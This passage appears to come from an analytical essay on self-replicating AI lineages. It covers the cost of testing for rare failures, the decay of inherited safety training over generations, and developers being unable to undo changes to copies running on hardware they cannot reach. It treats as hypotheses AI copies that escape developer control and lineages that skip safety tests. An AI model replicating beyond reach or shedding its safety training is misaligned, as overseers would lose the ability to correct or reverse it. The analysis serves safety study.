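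Rare failures are even harder to test for. To be 95% confident that a variant fails catastrophically less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester has to see about 30,000 tasks without a failure. That would cost $15, or 200 times the price of the training, and the test would have to be repeated after each change. Müller and colleagues argue that judging AI by its behavior limits what people can rule out, and the expense of these tests shows that limit in practice. The limit applies equally to a lineage checking its own descendants. A lineage that skipped the tests would be cheaper to run and more likely to pass on hidden defects.

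### Cheap changes are easy to lose

A small amount of training can usually remove a behavior that a small amount of training added, as the experiments on refusals and emergent misalignment showed. In a lineage, each generation's training could remove something an earlier generation gained. If each round preserved 90% of an inherited disposition, about 35% of it would remain after ten rounds.

Hintze's tiny models lost facts in the same way when nothing selected for them. A lineage that selected its copies only for speed or earnings could therefore lose its inherited safety training without anyone trying to remove it. It could just as easily lose a harmful trait that didn't help it reproduce. Checking each generation for traits that aren't selected for would add to the cost of testing, which already exceeds the cost of training.

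An expensive change isn't necessarily durable. Adding facts can cost far more than adding a disposition, yet models often lose those facts when trained on new ones. The best evidence of durability comes from leaving knowledge out of training. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on filtered data, so further training had no hidden knowledge to bring back.

Saved copies are the cheapest protection against such losses, since restoring an earlier version takes no training. They would help a lineage recover from a bad change and help people reverse a change they didn't want. But restoring or retraining a model requires access to its weights, so a developer can't undo changes to a copy running on hardware it can't reach, however cheap the fix would be.
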